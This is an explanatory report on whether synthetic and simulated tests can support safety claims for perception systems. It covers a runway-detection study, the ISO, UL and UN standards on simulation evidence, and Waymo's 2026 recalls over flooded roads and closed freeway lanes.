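The detectors were tested only on synthetic images, from airports not in the training set. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, while training on all five sources gave the best average. Such comparisons are useful when a team has no real images, because a detector's score will probably change on real images if it changes a lot between synthetic sources. Consistent scores across sources are weaker evidence of how a detector will perform in reality, since all of these images show good weather.

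In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real landings. Working with Airbus, they trained the detectors on 1,000 real daytime images, 10,000 images from X-Plane 12, or both. The test set had 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight airports that were not in the training data. No detector had trained on a real night image. The table gives average precision, in per cent, over a range of overlap thresholds.

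| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| synthetic, half day and half night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that synthetic images can help in a condition with no real training data. However, Chigot and colleagues do not report a night score for a detector trained on synthetic daytime images, so part of the gain may come from having 199 airports instead of 19. The night score is still far below the day score.

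For a safety claim, the experiment supports using synthetic images for training but not for testing. The researchers report no scores on synthetic night images, so readers cannot calculate the gap between scores on synthetic and real night images. The researchers have the data to measure this gap, which would show whether the gap by day predicts the gap at night.

### What standards and regulators ask

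ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed. As Borg and colleagues describe it, developers verify that the system handles known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk. Synthetic tests suit the first task but are a poor way of finding unknown scenarios, so they provide little evidence that a list of conditions is complete.

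ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, asks for complete datasets. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO reviews within three years and then extends, turns into a full standard or withdraws. Abbaspour and colleagues regard the existing standards as high-level guidance and propose turning the dataset properties into measurable limits, each traceable to a safety requirement. A developer who did this would have to state how many samples a cell needs, which a coverage percentage does not always specify.

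The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case for products that drive without human supervision. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test, so a developer may cite simulation but has to argue that the results hold for the real product.

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles let manufacturers use virtual tests for approval if they show that the simulation tools are credible. The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving take the same approach and list five properties to assess: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, whether the software and its input data are correct, whether their users are competent, and whether the tools suit the purpose. The guidelines also combine simulation with track tests, public-road drives, an audit and in-service monitoring. The global regulations that a UN forum approved in June 2026 build on this work.

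These documents therefore accept simulation as part of the evidence. They leave the manufacturer to set and defend the margin between simulated and real results, but do not explain how to do so in a cell without real data. An assessor would have to judge whether the neighbouring cells are close enough.

### Waymo's recalls

Simulation is one of the three pillars of Waymo's approach to safety. The company recalled its whole fleet several times in 2026. In the United States, a recall can be a software update, and makers report recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

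On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit, and the water swept it away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over a software fault that affected driving on roads with higher speed limits. According to NHTSA's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the software "may allow the vehicle to slow and then drive into standing water". Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

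Waymo temporarily tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In effect, it shrank the ODD while it worked on the software.

In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) after some drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes, and again for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready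 Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways until it has a final remedy.

Both conditions had been foreseen. ISO's taxonomy includes them in its categories for road surface and temporary structures, and Waymo's examples of what its world model can generate, published in February, included a flooded suburb. Being able to list and render a condition is evidently not enough to support a safety claim.

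The flood recall may not concern detection. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car but still let it continue. If so, the system would have passed a test of whether it detects standing water, and the fault was in deciding what to do next. The system may instead have seen the water but misjudged its depth, a perception error that a detection test would also miss. In either case, a safety claim about detecting water would have been true and the car would still have driven into the creek. The reports on closed lanes do not establish whether the cars failed to see the signs and cones or saw them and planned badly.

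The recalls also do not show that Waymo's simulator was wrong. To judge that, an outsider would need to know whether the company had simulated flooded high-speed roads and closed freeway lanes before the incidents, how often, and with what results. Waymo may have seen the failures in simulation and misjudged their importance, or it may never have run the scenarios.

Even a perfect simulator could have missed a failure this rare. Suppose the fleet met 10,000 closed lanes and entered 11 of them, a rate of 0.11 per cent. The number of closures is invented but plausible, since Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. A simulator that reproduced this rate exactly would have about a 72 per cent chance of showing no entries in 300 test runs. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the team would have to simulate about 2,700 closures, as varied as those on real freeways.
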